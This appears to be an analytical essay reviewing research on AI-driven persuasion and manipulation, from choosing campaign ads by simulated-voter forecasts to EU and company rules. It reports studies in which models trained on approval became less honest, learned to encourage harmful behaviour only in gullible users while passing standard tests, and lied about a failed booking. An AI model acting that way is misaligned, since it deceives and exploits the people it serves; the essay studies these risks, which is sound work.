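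People can manipulate others using only true statements. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 per cent of people survive an operation or that 10 per cent die. Both are true, but patients may choose differently depending on which they hear. A surgeon who picks the first wording to stop the patient thinking about the risk is exploiting a framing effect. In practice, this is hard to distinguish from ordinary explanation, because the surgeon has to use some wording.

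A forecast of irrational choices is more useful to a manipulator than to an honest persuader, because it identifies what will change people's choices without giving them a reason. For example, a shop that knows which customers panic when an offer is about to end can show a false deadline only to those customers. An honest persuader can use a forecast of how people respond to good reasons to decide which facts to mention.

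### Choosing the best of many messages

The simplest way to turn forecasts into influence is to have a model write many messages, test them on simulated people and send the one with the highest predicted effect. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that US Republican campaigns already use Aaru, a company that simulates local voters and predicts how they may respond to ads. Aaru's users told Axios that it models voters well, but their claim is weak evidence that it picks the best ad.

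The gain from this method depends on three numbers. Suppose the true effects of the messages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, and the forecasts have a correlation of r with the true effects. A message whose forecast is z standard deviations above the average forecast will then have a true effect that is, on average, r × σ × z above the average effect. The campaign picks the message with the highest z out of N, and the expected value of that highest z, written m, depends only on N:

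`expected gain = r × σ × m`

The value of m is 1.54 for 10 messages, 2.51 for 100 and 3.85 for 10,000. The table gives the gain over a randomly chosen message, assuming for illustration that σ is 1 percentage point.

| Correlation (r) | 10 messages | 100 messages | 10,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 1.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.50 | 2.31 |
| 0.9 | 1.38 | 2.26 | 3.47 |

With 100 messages, doubling the correlation from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles the gain, while writing 100 times as many messages raises the gain by only about half.

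The calculation makes some generous assumptions. It treats the messages as independent, but a model asked for 100 messages may write 100 similar ones, which reduces σ. It also assumes the correlation holds among messages with the same aim, but GPT-4's was lower in megastudies, which are closer to this situation. Finally, its baseline is a random choice, which an experienced campaigner may beat.

Real ads give a better idea of σ. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 video ads that American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. All of them supported Democrats or attacked Republicans. The true effects on vote choice had an estimated standard deviation of 1.4 points in 2018, as corrected in the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. In 2020 it was 0.5 points for races below the presidency and 0.3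 for the presidential race. With 100 ads and a correlation of 0.6, the gains would be about 2.1, 0.75 and 0.45 points respectively.

A correlation of 0.6 may be hard to reach. Hewitt and colleagues checked whether features such as an ad's tone, its messenger or its use of anger predicted its effect. Features that predicted success in one election usually failed to do so in another. A language model could use more context than a list of features captures, but it would have the same problem if its knowledge came from earlier elections.

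Campaigns can also test ads on real people, so the added risk from simulation comes partly from its low cost. Hewitt and colleagues assume that an ad costs $15,000 to produce and $2.50 per person to test. At those prices, producing 100 ads and testing each on 500 people would cost $1.625 million. A simulation could screen 100 scripts before the campaign films any of them. Tests on real people are also imprecise. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and each measurement is typically off by 1 point, the correlation between measured and true effects is about 0.45. A simulation with the same correlation would be as useful for choosing an ad.

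The same formula applies to choosing a message for one person, where σ is how much that person's response would vary between messages and r is how well the model predicts those differences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model that knows someone's biases and emotional vulnerabilities could choose the framing most likely to overcome their resistance. The weak results for digital twins and personalised persuasion suggest that r is still low for individuals, so better prediction could add more here than it has so far.

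### Messages that work by misleading people

A high predicted effect doesn't show whether a message informs people or misleads them. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when a model learns from a simulated audience's preferences. Two small models, one Qwen and one Llama, wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o mini played 20 people who chose between the two versions, and El and Zou trained the models on the versions most of them preferred.

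The improvement carried over to real people in the one case El and Zou checked. People preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons, compared with 55.9 per cent for the simulated audience. The participants only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy.

Training often made the messages less honest, even though the models were told to be truthful. The table shows the percentage of messages that GPT-4o judged to have each problem, before and after the version of training that also taught models to predict the audience's comments.

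| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

El and Zou report a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing in Llama's sales pitches, but that is about three more deceptive pitches out of 1,024. The rise in dishonesty in Qwen's social media posts is much harder to dismiss, though Llama's posts became more accurate. Selecting for approval therefore tended to increase dishonesty in these tests, but did not always do so.

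### Learning from users' reactions

A chatbot can also learn to exploit people without anyone asking it for a forecast. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on approval from simulated users:

1. The model talked to users played by another language model.
2. The simulated users gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
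3. The researchers trained the model to produce more replies like the approved ones and fewer like the others.
4. They repeated the process with the updated model.

In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for people who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Users whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot approved of replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour, while the rest approved of good advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users approved of encouragement, the model learned to encourage them and give everyone else appropriate advice.

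The model did this because treating the two groups differently earned it the most approval. In effect, it had learned to predict who would reward bad advice. The result also held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

The harm was hard to detect and prevent. When 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Filtering out harmful conversations helped in some settings. But in a ticket-booking setting where the booking system failed, filtering led the model to stop lying about the failure and talk users out of the trip instead.

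The main weakness of this study is that Williams and colleagues simulated all the users and decided what the vulnerable ones would reward. Real people may give less consistent feedback and reveal less about themselves. The experiment shows that a model can learn to target a small group when feedback rewards doing so, but not how often this happens with real users.

Later work shows that at least one company trains its chatbot on real users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts whether a user of Meta's chatbot will mark a reply with a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average predictions correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts. Training the chatbot to score well on these predictions, alongside helpfulness and safety, increased hearts by 28 per cent in a live test.

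Greater weight on hearts also lowered the chatbot's scores for helpfulness and safety, and some versions learned to end with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, which is far less serious than encouraging drug use. But companies can already predict and increase users' approval at scale, so some of the conditions for Williams and colleagues' result exist.

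### Measuring manipulation in people

The most direct evidence comes from Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a choice between two food supplements. They then either discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro or read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards they gave their view again and could back it with money, for example by giving up part of a bonus to try a supplement.

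In both versions, Gemini had a hidden goal of moving people towards one side. In one, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of its replies contained a manipulative tactic in the first version and 8.8 per cent in the second.

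Both versions of Gemini were generally more effective than the cards on policy and investments. Gemini was least effective on health, where the version not told to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Results also differed between countries, with India's differing most from the rest, so a test in one country or on one subject is a poor guide to others.

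Telling Gemini to manipulate people usually made no significant difference to how many changed their minds or acted. There were exceptions, such as strengthening people's existing views about investments. This comparison is more informative than the comparison with the cards, because people who talked to Gemini may have changed their minds for good reasons.

Gemini was less successful when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more successful when it disparaged other groups. These correlations don't show which tactics work, since Gemini may have appealed to fear because someone was already resisting.

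The study also didn't test whether better predictions would make manipulation more effective. If appeals to fear put most people off but work on a few, using them on everyone could have no benefit on average, while a model that could identify those few could use them effectively. Researchers could test this with a harmless choice by giving a model accurate predictions about some participants and none about others. The test would need real people, because Gemini used manipulative tactics at a higher rate in Akbulut and colleagues' simulated conversations than with real participants.

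### Laws and company policies

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans harmful systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

The first ban covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those designed to do so. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, it applies even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone. It could cover a chatbot that learned from users' feedback to exploit them. The second ban may help such users less, because gullibility is not one of the vulnerabilities it lists.

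Choosing ads by their predicted effect is probably legal in most cases. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the Commission considers personalised ads "not inherently manipulative" unless they use banned techniques or exploit vulnerabilities. The law also requires significant harm, which makes it hard to apply to an ad that slightly misleads millions of people. Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals can add up to a large one for society, and they count manipulative attempts as harmful even when they fail.

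The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes an exploratory threshold in Google DeepMind's safety framework for models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. The threshold concerns direct conversations with a model, so it doesn't clearly cover a campaign that uses simulated voters to choose its ads.

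In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Anthropic published measurements of its models' persuasiveness in 2024, but the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy set no threshold for persuasion.

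### Small effects, competition and benefits

One reason to expect limited harm is that campaign messages have little effect outside surveys. Kalla and Broockman examined 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact in American general elections almost never persuades meaningful numbers of voters. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that ads have about one-hundredth of the effect in the field that they have in survey tests. A gain of 0.75 points in a survey would then shrink to 0.0075 points in the field, or about 75 votes per million people.

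Small effects can still matter to a campaign with a large budget. Hewitt and colleagues use an estimate that TV advertising costs about $200 per vote gained, so $5 million buys 25,000 votes. In surveys, the average ad from the 2020 races below the presidency had an effect of 1.2 points. If all ads' effects shrink by the same proportion outside surveys, choosing the ad predicted to work best out of 100 would raise the total to about 33,000 votes if predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.3, and to about 41,000 if the correlation were 0.6. The extra 8,000 votes could decide a close race, though they would not change most elections.

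Opponents with similar tools and budgets could cancel out much of the advantage by using the same methods. But Hewitt and colleagues argue that testing ads favours well-funded campaigns, because they can show the best ad to more people. Competition also offers little protection in a private conversation with a chatbot, where nobody is arguing the other side.

Accurate forecasts also have good uses. A health agency could use the same calculation to choose which vaccination reminder to send, and a bank could warn customers who are likely to fall for a false deadline. Platforms could look for posts likely to mislead people. Williams and colleagues found that language models could recognise openly harmful replies but often missed subtler ones, so this screening would probably miss some of the most skilful manipulation.

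*Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) gives an example of beneficial persuasion. Rewording news with a language model made readers more receptive to news from across the party divide. But when OpenAI's o3-mini simulated 176 Republican participants, it overestimated how well this would work.
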